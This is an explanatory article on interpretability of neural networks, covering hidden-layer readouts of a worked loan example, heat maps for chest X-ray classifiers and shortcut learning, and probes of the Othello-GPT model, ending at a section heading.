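# Explaining a neural network by its hidden activations, and when the explanation justifies trust

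## What a hidden-layer readout is, and what trusting a decision requires

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one set of numbers into another by passing them through layers of simple arithmetic units. The input numbers may represent the pixels of an X-ray, the words of a question or the details of a loan application, and the output numbers a diagnosis, the next word of a reply or a decision to lend. The layers in between are called hidden because the user neither supplies their contents nor receives them, but anyone who runs the network can record the number that each hidden unit produces for a given input, which is called the unit's activation.

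A list of several thousand activations explains nothing to most people, and no one wrote down the network's rules in a form that would help. Engineers choose only how a network learns, and the learning sets the weights, the numbers that fix how strongly one unit affects another. So researchers translate activations into something a person can understand, such as a coloured heat map, a label or an English sentence. Any such translation is a readout. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the wider field, interpretability, as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, beyond observing their outputs. The field is older than the current boom. Geoffrey Hinton found units standing for recognisable features in a small network in 1986, and in 1991 Jeffrey Elman traced the hidden states of another as it processed a sentence word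 by word.

People are often given a readout as a reason to accept a network's decision. To justify accepting it, the readout must do more than translate the hidden activations correctly, and a very small network is enough to show how much more.

### A loan network worked by hand

A fictional network decides loan applications from two inputs, the applicant's income and a score that the lender has given their postcode, both on a scale from 0 to 1. One applicant has an income of 0.6 and a postcode score of 0.9. The network has two hidden units. Each computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero, an operation written as "max(0, …)" below. The final score is a weighted sum of the two units' outputs plus a constant.

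- Unit 1 = max(0, income − 0.2) = max(0, 0.6 − 0.2) = 0.40
- Unit 2 = max(0, 0.2 × income + postcode − 0.5) = max(0, 0.12 + 0.9 − 0.5) = 0.52
- Score = unit 1 − 1.5 × unit 2 + 0.1 = 0.40 − 0.78 + 0.1 = −0.28

A score below zero means refusal, so this applicant gets no loan.

Unit 1 contributed +0.40 to the score, unit 2 contributed −0.78, and the constant added 0.1. These three figures add up exactly to the score. The readout also passes an intervention test, which involves changing an activation and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Setting only unit 2 to zero raises the score to 0.40 + 0.1 = 0.50, an approval, so unit 2 caused the refusal. Setting only unit 1 to zero lowers the score to −0.68, which is still a refusal.

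Tracing the arithmetic back to the inputs is no harder. While both units stay above zero, the network reduces to 0.7 × income − 1.5 × postcode + 0.65. To be approved, the applicant would have needed either a postcode score of 0.71 with the same income, or an income of 1.0, the top of the scale, with the same postcode. These are counterfactual explanations, which feature prominently in arguments about the legal right to an explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) gives the example of a bank telling someone that $5,000 more income would have secured the loan. The explanations here apply only to this applicant. For someone with the same income and a postcode score of 0.3, unit 2 is at zero, so small changes in postcode have no effect.

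Even a readout this good doesn't show whether a postcode is a good ground for refusing anyone a loan. Suppose two lenders run this same network on this same applicant. One has compared the network's decisions with ten years of repayments and found that it picks out defaulters well. The other copied the weights from a lender abroad, where postcodes mean something quite different. Both get +0.40 and −0.78, so nobody can tell from the readout that the first lender's refusal is well founded and the second's is baseless. The first lender must still ask whether the refusal is fair, because a postcode can stand in for ethnicity or for having poor neighbours.

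### The same numbers under a better name

Suppose someone at the lender labels unit 2 "financial stability" when drafting the letter to the applicant. The letter then lists income as +0.40 and financial stability as −0.78. The label makes the refusal sound like ordinary caution, though no weight has changed.

The label is both unsupported and backwards. Unit 2 rises with income, and a high value counts against the applicant, so if the unit really measured stability, being stable would count against the applicant. Few readers of the letter would notice this, because it seems natural to read the minus sign as a lack of stability.

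*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) recounts how the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized this habit in 1976, calling it the "wishful mnemonic". His example was programmers who named a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" and then believed that it understood. He suggested renaming the loop "G0034" to see whether anyone still thought it implemented some part of understanding. The same remedy works on the lender's letter, because a reader who sees only "unit 2: −0.78" may accept the arithmetic but has no reason to infer anything more from it.

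In larger networks, an accurate name for a unit can be hard to find. Some of what a network represents may have no natural description in human terms, and single units often respond strongly to several concepts that people see as unrelated, which Barez and colleagues discuss as polysemanticity. Unit 2, which mixes income and postcode, is a mild case. Many researchers have therefore moved from single units to features. A feature is a direction in activation space (a particular combination of many units) that they take to represent one concept. Features also need labels, and *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports numerous features whose automatically generated labels did not match their behaviour.

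*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties of explanations that help describe what went wrong in the letter. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, "unit 2: −0.78" is faithful but persuades no one, while "financial stability" is plausible but false. The paper's worst case is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but untrue explanation, and takes that explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

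They argue that people's approval cannot test faithfulness, because anyone able to judge whether the explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. (The loan network is an exception only because it fits on three lines.) They argue that usefulness cannot test faithfulness either, and imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed grounds for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon rely on the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, though none of the highlights reflect what the model did. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore treats utility as a separate, third quality and warns that unfaithful explanations can give users unjustified confidence.

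Language models make this problem worse because they produce fluent reasons so easily. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) accepts that such reasons can help summarise a pattern or suggest a hypothesis, but a model that explains a choice in coherent psychological language may have generated a rationale without identifying where the choice came from. Still, perfect faithfulness is too much to demand, because an explanation simplifies and so loses something. Jacovi and Goldberg call for measures of degree, which would show whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular model and kind of input.

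### Four questions to put to a readout

The loan network suggests four questions that apply equally to a heat map and to a paragraph of English:

1. Is the information there?
2. Does the decision depend on it?
3. How much of the computation does the readout cover?
4. Is the decision right?

In the loan network, adding 0.2 to unit 1 recovers the income of 0.6, and a little more algebra on unit 2 recovers the postcode score. When such algebra is impractical, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict some property from the activations. A successful probe shows only that the property can be recovered from the hidden layer. If the loan network had a third hidden unit that copied the applicant's age but had a weight of zero in the final score, a probe could recover everyone's age perfectly even though age had no influence on any decision. The probe's success would therefore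 not be evidence of age discrimination.

Showing that a decision depends on an activation requires an intervention, such as setting unit 2 to zero, which reversed the refusal. Barez and colleagues use intervention to mark the boundary of their field. They treat a probe alone as descriptive, but as part of a causal analysis once someone uses the direction it found to change the model's activations and checks the result.

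The loan readout had complete coverage because it accounted for both units and the constant. Readouts of bigger networks are always partial, and a partial readout can mislead. For example, a letter that mentioned only unit 1, "+0.40 for income", would be faithful about that unit but would leave the applicant expecting a loan.

The networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a long list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the next steps in terms of a residual stream, a running list of numbers at each token position that every layer reads and adds to. Within a layer, attention heads copy information from one token's stream into another's. Then a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, a block of units much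 like those in the loan network, works on each position separately. A last step converts the stream into a score for every possible next token. Because the layers only add to the stream, its value after layer L is the starting list plus the output of every attention and MLP block from layer 1 to layer L, leaving aside a rescaling step. The loan score was also a sum of contributions, but a residual stream has hundreds of numbers at each position in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one, and GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers.

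Additivity lets a researcher attribute part of the result to a particular block, but it does not make that contribution understandable, because the contribution depends on everything earlier blocks put into the stream. A typical finding therefore covers one path among many. Barez and colleagues give the example of an analysis that concludes a certain MLP retrieves facts about Paris. That path may be real, but others may retrieve the same facts unnoticed. Similarly, researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that pushes a model towards or away from refusing requests, but this does not establish that the direction is the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one. Most methods for tracing such paths also explain the choice of a single token, whereas a reply may contain hundreds.

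### Reciting the steps and justifying them

Whether the decision is right is a different question, and people were asking it of computer programs well before anyone could look inside a large neural network. In the 1970s, researchers at MIT built the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an expert system, which is a program that applies the rules of human specialists. It advised physicians on doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose effective dose is close to its poisonous one. A later version could describe in English what it had done. For a patient whose blood calcium was above a certain level, it reported that it had set "the factor of reduction due to hypercalcemia" to 0.75.

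The report was accurate because the explanation routines translated the program's own code and the record of its execution. But as Swartout (1983) pointed out in *XPLAIN*, it didn't explain to a physician why calcium should lower the dose. High calcium and digitalis both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, and together they can set off a fatal rhythm. The designers used that knowledge when they wrote the rule, but the program ran without it, much as a cook can bake a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. Swartout's earlier conference paper, *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, had drawn the same distinction between describing what a program did and justifying it.

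In informal trials in 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the advisor and ask questions aloud. Some asked how it calculated a figure, which a translation of the code could answer. Others asked for reasons. One asked why the advisor proposed a temporary reduction, and the experimenter had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug.

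Swartout's solution was a system called XPLAIN, in which a second program wrote the advisor from a store of medical facts and a store of treatment principles, and recorded how it derived the finished rules from them. XPLAIN could then justify a request for the patient's potassium level by citing the causal chain from low potassium to a dangerous heart rhythm. The justification was only as good as the stored medical knowledge. XPLAIN prompted the developer for any numerical weights the reasoning needed.

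Somebody had a reason for making calcium lower the dose in the old advisor, even if the code did not preserve it, but nobody had a reason for setting the loan network's weight to −1.5. Training produced that weight because it reduced the error on past loans. Even a better readout can't recover reasoning that never existed, so any grounds for thinking the weight is a good one have to come from outside the activations.

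Huang and Grote describe where such grounds might come from. They reserve the word "justification" for the defence of using a model at all, across everyone it will judge, and distinguish epistemic from moral justification. Epistemic justification concerns reliability, which developers establish from the model's track record. The developers and the institution using the model share the burden of demonstrating it. Moral justification concerns fairness, legitimacy and the welfare of the people affected. An unreliable model will almost inevitably lack moral justification too, but a reliable one may still be unfair. A track record can also be misleading if it measures the wrong thing, and they cite the use of health costs as a stand-in for health needs. Similarly, a lender's repayment records don't show whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

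Huang and Grote note that some people reject justification at the level of the whole model and hold that justifying an algorithmic decision means conveying the reasons for that particular decision. The refused applicant might well agree, because a network can be right about a district on average and wrong about one of its residents.

Better explanations alone cannot show that a network's decisions deserve trust. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) observe that whether an explanation is faithful depends only on the model, while whether the model is reliable depends on how its outputs compare with real outcomes. They argue that even perfect faithfulness and reliability would not justify scientists in treating an explanation of a model as a discovery about nature, because neither check examines whether the model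 works as the phenomenon does. If the loan network predicted every default correctly and the readout were exact, it still would not follow that living in a certain postcode causes anyone to default.

### Warranted trust

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg (2020) start from the point that trust involves risk. A loan officer who acts on the network's decision risks lending to someone who defaults, and the applicant risks an undeserved refusal. Trust also needs an object, which they call a contract, meaning something stated that the user expects the system to do. An officer may reasonably trust the network to predict defaults but not to treat districts fairly, so asking whether the officer "trusts the network" is too vague without specifying what the network is trusted to do.

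Trust is warranted, on their definition, when the system's ability to keep the contract causes it. The test is whether changing that ability would change the trust. Suppose a polished screen design makes users confident in a model's predictions. If the predictions got worse and the design stayed the same, users would be just as confident, so their trust is unwarranted, even if the model happens to be excellent.

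They turn the definition into an experiment in which they measure people's trust, secretly make the model worse or better, and measure trust again. For the lender, this would mean replacing the model's weights with poor ones while the officers kept receiving tidy letters about financial stability. If the officers' confidence held steady, it was based on the letters. Other experimenters have asked whether adding an explanation makes people more willing to accept a decision, but a positive result would not show that the extra acceptance was warranted.

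They describe two kinds of warranted trust, intrinsic and extrinsic. Intrinsic trust is like trusting a doctor who cites sound studies for a recommendation. It requires the user to understand how the model really reasons and to find that this agrees with their existing view of good reasoning. Someone with no such view gains nothing from an explanation, however simple. Extrinsic trust is like trusting a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses, and it depends on how well the model was evaluated.

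The readout of the loan network bears mostly on the intrinsic route, where it may well be most useful for lowering trust. An officer who believes that postcode should never outweigh income can see −0.78 for postcode against +0.40 for income, and so has a sound reason to stop relying on the network for fair treatment. The officer would not have had that reason if shown only the label "financial stability".

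Explanations can also build warranted trust. Jacovi and Miller give the example of a credit-scoring model that is right only half the time, no better than a coin flip. An explanation reveals that its errors follow a pattern, and that it is right much more often about some groups of applicants than about others. The model has not improved, but a loan officer now knows when to rely on it. To establish this, someone had to compare the model's answers with what borrowers in each group actually did. That comparison warrants trust in next year's decisions only to the extent that next year's applicants resemble those in the test.

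## Heat maps from a chest X-ray classifier

The loan network's readout covered both of its hidden units. A chest X-ray classifier has too many units to list, so developers usually summarise them in a heat map (also called a saliency map), a coloured overlay on the areas of the image that contributed most to the diagnosis. They hope that a radiologist who sees the colour in the wrong place will distrust the result.

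### From activations to an overlay

Most chest X-ray classifiers are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer applies the same small pattern detectors at every position in an image. Each detector produces a grid of activations, called a feature map, with high values wherever its pattern occurs. In the last convolutional layer, the grid is coarse, often 7 × 7 cells for the entire X-ray. Many networks then average each of these feature maps and compute the score for a diagnosis as a weighted sum of the averages.

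The averaging throws away the positions. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, recovered them by applying the weights before the averaging instead of after it. Their method, class activation mapping or CAM, gives the cell at position (x, y) the value

M(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(x, y)

where fₖ(x, y) is the activation of unit k in that cell and wₖ is the weight that connects unit k to the diagnosis. Software then stretches the small grid over the X-ray and colours it in.

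Suppose a network has just two feature maps of 2 × 2 cells.

| | Weight | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Feature map 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Heat map | | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.0 |

The network's score is 0.5 × 0.5 + 1.0 × 0.75 = 1.0, which is also the average of the heat map. The bottom right corner therefore supplied three quarters of the score. If the network also adds a constant to the score, the map doesn't show it.

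The map still shows location after the addition over k, but it no longer shows which units contributed, and that is the only clue to what kind of pattern was there. The 3 in the corner came from one unit here, but a unit contributing 5 and another contributing −2 would have produced the same colour.

CAM works only on networks that average their last feature maps in this way. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) removed this restriction by computing the weights from gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the score changes as one activation increases. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all the cells of a feature map to get that map's weight, then adds up the weighted maps and sets any negative total to zero. In the example, raising any cell by 1 raises the score by 0.125 in map 1 and by 0.25 in map 2. The Grad-CAM values are therefore 0.25 in the top left and 0.75 in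 the bottom right. These are the CAM values divided by four, so the coloured heat map looks identical. Because Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero, its heat maps do not show areas that count against the diagnosis.

Selvaraju and colleagues conceded that a coarse patch of colour over a cat leaves it unclear why the network chose "tiger cat" specifically. In medicine, this uncertainty can be dangerous. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest drain. In a large public collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), many of the X-rays labelled as pneumothorax already show the drain. A network could learn to detect the drain and then miss patients who have not yet been treated. Its heat maps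 would still mark the chest, where a radiologist expects to find a pneumothorax.

### Networks that recognised the hospital

The drain is an example of a shortcut, something that accompanies a disease in the training data but is not a sign of the disease itself. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers published many networks that seemed to detect the infection from chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt networks of this type to find out what the networks had learned.

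The usual training data almost guaranteed a shortcut. The COVID-positive images were 408 X-rays of 262 patients, collected from websites and figures in scientific papers. The negative images were 112,120 X-rays of 30,805 patients at a single hospital, from the NIH collection. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues trained a standard convolutional network on these images and tested it on unused images from the same sources, then on two collections from the Valencia region of Spain. It lost half of its predictive performance on the Valencia images. Networks trained on the Valencia images also did badly on the first dataset, even though the positive and negative Valencia images came from the same region.

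To locate the shortcuts, they drew heat maps with Expected Gradients, which compares an X-ray with a set of COVID-negative reference images and assigns each pixel a share of the difference in the classifier's output. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted the marker that distinguishes the patient's left from right, arrows left over from journal figures, the bottom corners of the image or the diaphragm.

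They then tested the markers by swapping them between one positive and one negative X-ray. The log odds of COVID rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. Hardly any of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of an image, where they tended to appear in the positive collection, raised the log odds by 6.57. Each figure comes from a single image or pair, so the experiment shows that the networks used these cues but doesn't measure how often the cues decided a case. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the team audited hundreds of models.

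Zech and colleagues had found a similar problem with pneumonia, and their case shows that a heat map may reveal little of the shortcut a network uses. Radiologists' reports mentioned pneumonia for 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York but only 1.2% of those from NIH. A network trained on both scored an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. AUC is the probability that a network ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so random guessing would give 0.5. Ranking patients by their hospital alone gave 0.861 on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH data.

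A second network, trained to identify the hospital, recognised 99.95% of the NIH images. Its heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. Removing the token would not have solved the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 cells in the grid were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. Differences in image processing or compression can affect a whole X-ray, including the lungs. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that image sharpness and contrast alone helped separate positive from negative cases in COVIDx, an early public COVID-19 dataset. A network that relied on sharpness could easily produce a heat map that highlighted the lungs, which would give a radiologist no reason to object.

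### Maps that survive the loss of the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that some popular kinds of heat map, unlike those discussed so far, hardly depend on the network. They replaced a trained image classifier's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output, and drew a new map at each stage. By the end the network had lost everything it had learned, so a map that described it should have changed completely.

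Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same throughout. Guided Backpropagation traces gradients back to the pixels but discards the negative ones, which makes its pictures crisp. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies such a picture by a Grad-CAM map. Selvaraju and colleagues had proposed it to supply the detail that Grad-CAM lacks, such as the stripes of the tiger cat. Much of that detail seems to have come from the photograph itself. Adebayo and colleagues showed that an edge detector, which uses no trained network, produces very similar pictures.

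With two more methods, integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, randomising the weights scrambled which pixels counted for and against the answer. But the outline of a bird remained recognisable after several stages of randomisation, and a person comparing the maps by eye could have missed the change.

In a second test they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a network could only memorise them. The network got more than 95% of the training images right but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of each handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise digits.

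*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that these results depend on the task. If a picture contains a single object, nearly any map will highlight it. Guided Backpropagation passed when the pictures contained both a digit and a shape, only one of which determined the label. It marked the relevant object and gave visibly different maps for a random network. The plain gradient also passed. This weakens the case against particular methods, but passing either version of the test shows little. The COVID networks had learned to use the markers, so a map that highlighted a marker would change when their weights did.

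### Where radiologists point

Researchers can also judge a heat map by comparing it with a radiologist's outline of the diseased area. Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and colleagues published the best-known comparison in 2022, which Harvard Medical School describes in *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*. They tested seven methods on ten conditions, and all seven did worse than human experts. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* reports that Grad-CAM did best but still differed significantly from the human benchmark. Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'* reports that the team concluded the maps were not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

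*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) still found a gap between Grad-CAM and radiologists on 520 findings from the same benchmark. The hottest point of the map fell inside the finding's outline 57.5% of the time for a convolutional network and 38.1% for a vision transformer, which processes patches of an image much as a language model processes tokens. Points chosen by radiologists fell inside it 88.8% of the time. Both networks' maps had passed the weight-randomisation test.

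Results varied greatly with the condition. The convolutional network's map hit the target for 96.4% of enlarged hearts at NIH, but for only 5.3% of cases of pleural thickening in X-rays from Hanoi. The first figure is less impressive than it looks because the heart is in much the same place in every chest. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, measured how much this matters by drawing a box around the hot area of each map and then moving the box elsewhere in the image. For enlarged hearts, a box in a fixed position succeeded every time under a lenient scoring rule. CAM and Grad-CAM beat the moved boxes on only two to four of seven findings in one dataset and two of eight in another. Three radiologists beat them on between four and seven findings, which shows that the test can be passed.

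But a low score is hard to interpret. The map may misrepresent the network, or it may correctly show that the network relies on something other than the disease, as in the COVID audit. A map that agrees with a radiologist is plausible but may not be faithful to the network. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) warns against treating better overlap as proof that a classifier depends on the lesion. It cites a brain-tumour dataset in which the image outside the tumour is enough to predict the tumour's type.

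Researchers can test a heat map's faithfulness more directly by altering the highlighted area and measuring how far the classifier's score falls. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), however, the result depends on the size of the altered patches, what replaces them, and whether researchers track the score for the predicted diagnosis or the true one.

### Whether a map can flag a wrong diagnosis

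More practically, a hospital that installs a classifier needs to know when a particular diagnosis is probably wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heat maps provide that warning. They trained their two networks on NIH images and applied them to 25,554 X-rays from NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi, checking each X-ray for up to twelve conditions, for a total of 303,768 decisions per network. Depending on the network and site, between 47% and 66% of the positive findings were false, so there were many errors to detect.

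For each positive finding, they measured how strongly the heat concentrated on the chest by dividing the share of heat inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupies. A map with 60% of its heat in a chest that fills 40% of the image scores 1.5. If sensible-looking maps accompanied correct diagnoses, true positives would score higher than false positives. For the convolutional network's Grad-CAM maps, the AUC for separating the two by this score was 0.484 at NIH and 0.487 at Stanford, no better than chance, and 0.618 in Hanoi. The network's confidence, measured as the distance between its output and the threshold for a positive finding, separated them better at all three sites, with AUCs of about 0.61 to 0.69.

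In Hanoi, 56.6% of this network's positive findings were false. Keeping only the more confident half reduced that to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated heat reduced it to 50.3%. At NIH, selecting by heat slightly raised the share of false findings. Combining confidence with heat concentration didn't help either. After accounting for confidence, more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong at NIH, and a rule that learned this relation gave worse warnings in Hanoi, where the relation was reversed.

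The way CAM is calculated partly explains the failure. In the 2 × 2 example, the heat map's average exactly equaled the score because both came from the same activations and weights. The map shows how much each location contributed to the score, so it can't serve as an independent check on the decision. When the convolutional network wrongly gives a disease a high score, the activations that raised the score are usually in the chest, as they are when the network is right.

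Some errors cannot appear on a heat map. At Stanford, the convolutional network detected only 0.8% of pulmonary edema cases, down from 42.4% at NIH, yet it still ranked patients with edema well above most others, with an AUC of 0.83. The threshold chosen at NIH was wrong for Stanford, and the network applies the threshold only after computing the score. Ranking can also get worse on new data. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports AUC losses of roughly 0.2 to 0.3 when models trained on one public dataset were tested on another.

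Chapagai and colleagues reduced each map to one number and did not ask radiologists to read the maps. A radiologist who checks whether the colour covers a particular shadow has more information than that number gives. However, in a randomised study the paper cites, explanations did not protect clinicians from being misled by a biased model.

### Searching for faults

Defenders of heat maps can accept most of this, because their best evidence is that the maps help people find faults in a model, not that they certify its answers. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined a deep neural network and a classifier that used Fisher vectors, an older technique. Both scored very well on a standard set of 9,963 photographs. The researchers drew the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a classifier's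 output among the pixels so that the shares add up to that output.

On pictures of horses, the neural network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's highlighted a source tag in the lower left corner, a copyright notice that appeared in about a fifth of the horse photographs. Cutting out the tag significantly lowered the older classifier's "horse" score but left the neural network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". Accuracy on the test photographs had not revealed this fault, since many of them carried the tag too. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that the organisers and entrants of the competition that used these photographs had overlooked the tags for years, and argues that a single heat map can be enough to expose such a fault.

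It was enough here because the tag occupied one corner and anyone could see that it was not a horse. The neural network had a less obvious shortcut. It recognised aeroplanes partly from the padding added to make images square, which for aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when inspecting the maps by hand and found it only after software had grouped the maps for the whole dataset. Janizek drew the same lesson from the COVID audit. He told the Allen School (2021), his computer science department at the University of Washington, that problems become clear only after looking at many images.

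DeGrave and colleagues also argue for using maps because tests at other hospitals can miss shortcuts too. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction the X-ray beam had travelled through the body, at new hospitals as well as old ones. If either was correlated with COVID in both places, a network could use it and still pass an outside test. A good track record would then overstate how much the network had learned about the disease, and a map might reveal why.

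They conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such systems in clinics. The horse tag and the COVID markers support a narrower recommendation, that developers should look through many maps before release and investigate anything odd by editing the images. Neither case gives a hospital grounds to trust a network whose maps look normal. Chapagai and colleagues advise a hospital with a limited number of labelled X-rays to use them to reset the thresholds and confidence scores before using any to check the heat maps.

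## The board position inside a network trained on Othello moves

Heat maps are hard to check partly because nobody knows exactly what a chest X-ray classifier should compute on its way to a diagnosis. In a board game, by contrast, the rules determine the position after every move, so a researcher who suspects that a network tracks the position can compare the readout with the actual position, square by square.

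In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The player then flips the trapped discs to that colour, so a disc can change colour many times in a game.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT only to predict the next move in a game from the earlier moves alone. Each token names the square where a player put a disc. The network has eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers. The researchers did not give it the rules or any sign that the squares form a grid. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 championship games.

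On new games, the top choice of the version trained on random games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another network on data that left out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%. But a network might predict legal moves from a long list of correlations between moves, without representing a board.

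### Training a probe

To look for the board, they trained probes, which takes four steps:

1. Run the network on many unfinished games and record the 512 numbers at the latest move, after a chosen layer.
2. Work out the true position from the rules and label each square black, white or empty.
3. For each square, train a small classifier to predict the label from the 512 numbers, leaving the network's own weights alone.
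4. Count the classifier's errors on examples kept out of its training.

They tried two kinds of classifier. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the activations for each label and picks the label with the largest sum. A nonlinear probe has a hidden layer of its own, like the loan network. These are the lowest error rates that each kind reached at any layer:

| | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
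|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear probe | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about half the time. Probes of the untrained network do much better because even random weights pass on some information about which squares the players have used. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a probe of a language model with random weights predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. A probe's accuracy therefore means little without a comparison. Here, the useful comparison is between the error rates of 25.4% for the untrained network and 1.7% for the trained one.

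The list of moves determines the position, so a powerful enough probe could find a record of the moves in the activations and work out the flips itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this possibility about Othello-GPT because the successful probes were nonlinear. The same kind of probe got a quarter of the squares wrong on the untrained network. That only partly answers this concern, because training might only have put the moves into a form that the probe could use more easily.

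### Arbitrary labels as a control

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Their probes used the activations of a language model called ELMo to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags applied to each word in a sentence. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always be tagged as a past-tense verb. ELMo could not have learned these pairings, so the probe had to memorise them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

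| Probe | Real tags | Arbitrary tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the large nonlinear probe also reached 92.8% accuracy on the arbitrary tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence that ELMo sorts words by grammar. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy on the real tags by a tenth of a percentage point and made the result much more informative. Barez and colleagues still describe selectivity as a check against reading too much into a probe's accuracy.

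*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a control score reflects only the probe. Each arbitrary tag depends only on the word, so activations that identify the word help the probe predict the tag. *Refit the Probe* (2026) instead uses a control that swaps whole sequences of labels between inputs. In networks trained to track whether a string has so far contained an odd number of ones, the control probes stayed at 50%, the same as guessing, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%.

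*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) tests whether the accuracy of probes on Othello-GPT is evidence that the network computes flips. For comparison, Garg trained classifiers on a simple summary of the moves: whether anyone had played on a square, which player, and how long ago. These classifiers never saw Othello-GPT's activations or simulated a flip, yet they got 80% of the squares right. A linear probe of Othello-GPT for black, white and empty got only 74%, so its accuracy provides no evidence that the network computes flips. Garg's nonlinear probe, trained on fewer positions than Li and colleagues had used, reached 89%, which closes 45% of the gap between the classifiers' accuracy and a perfect score.

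### Editing the board

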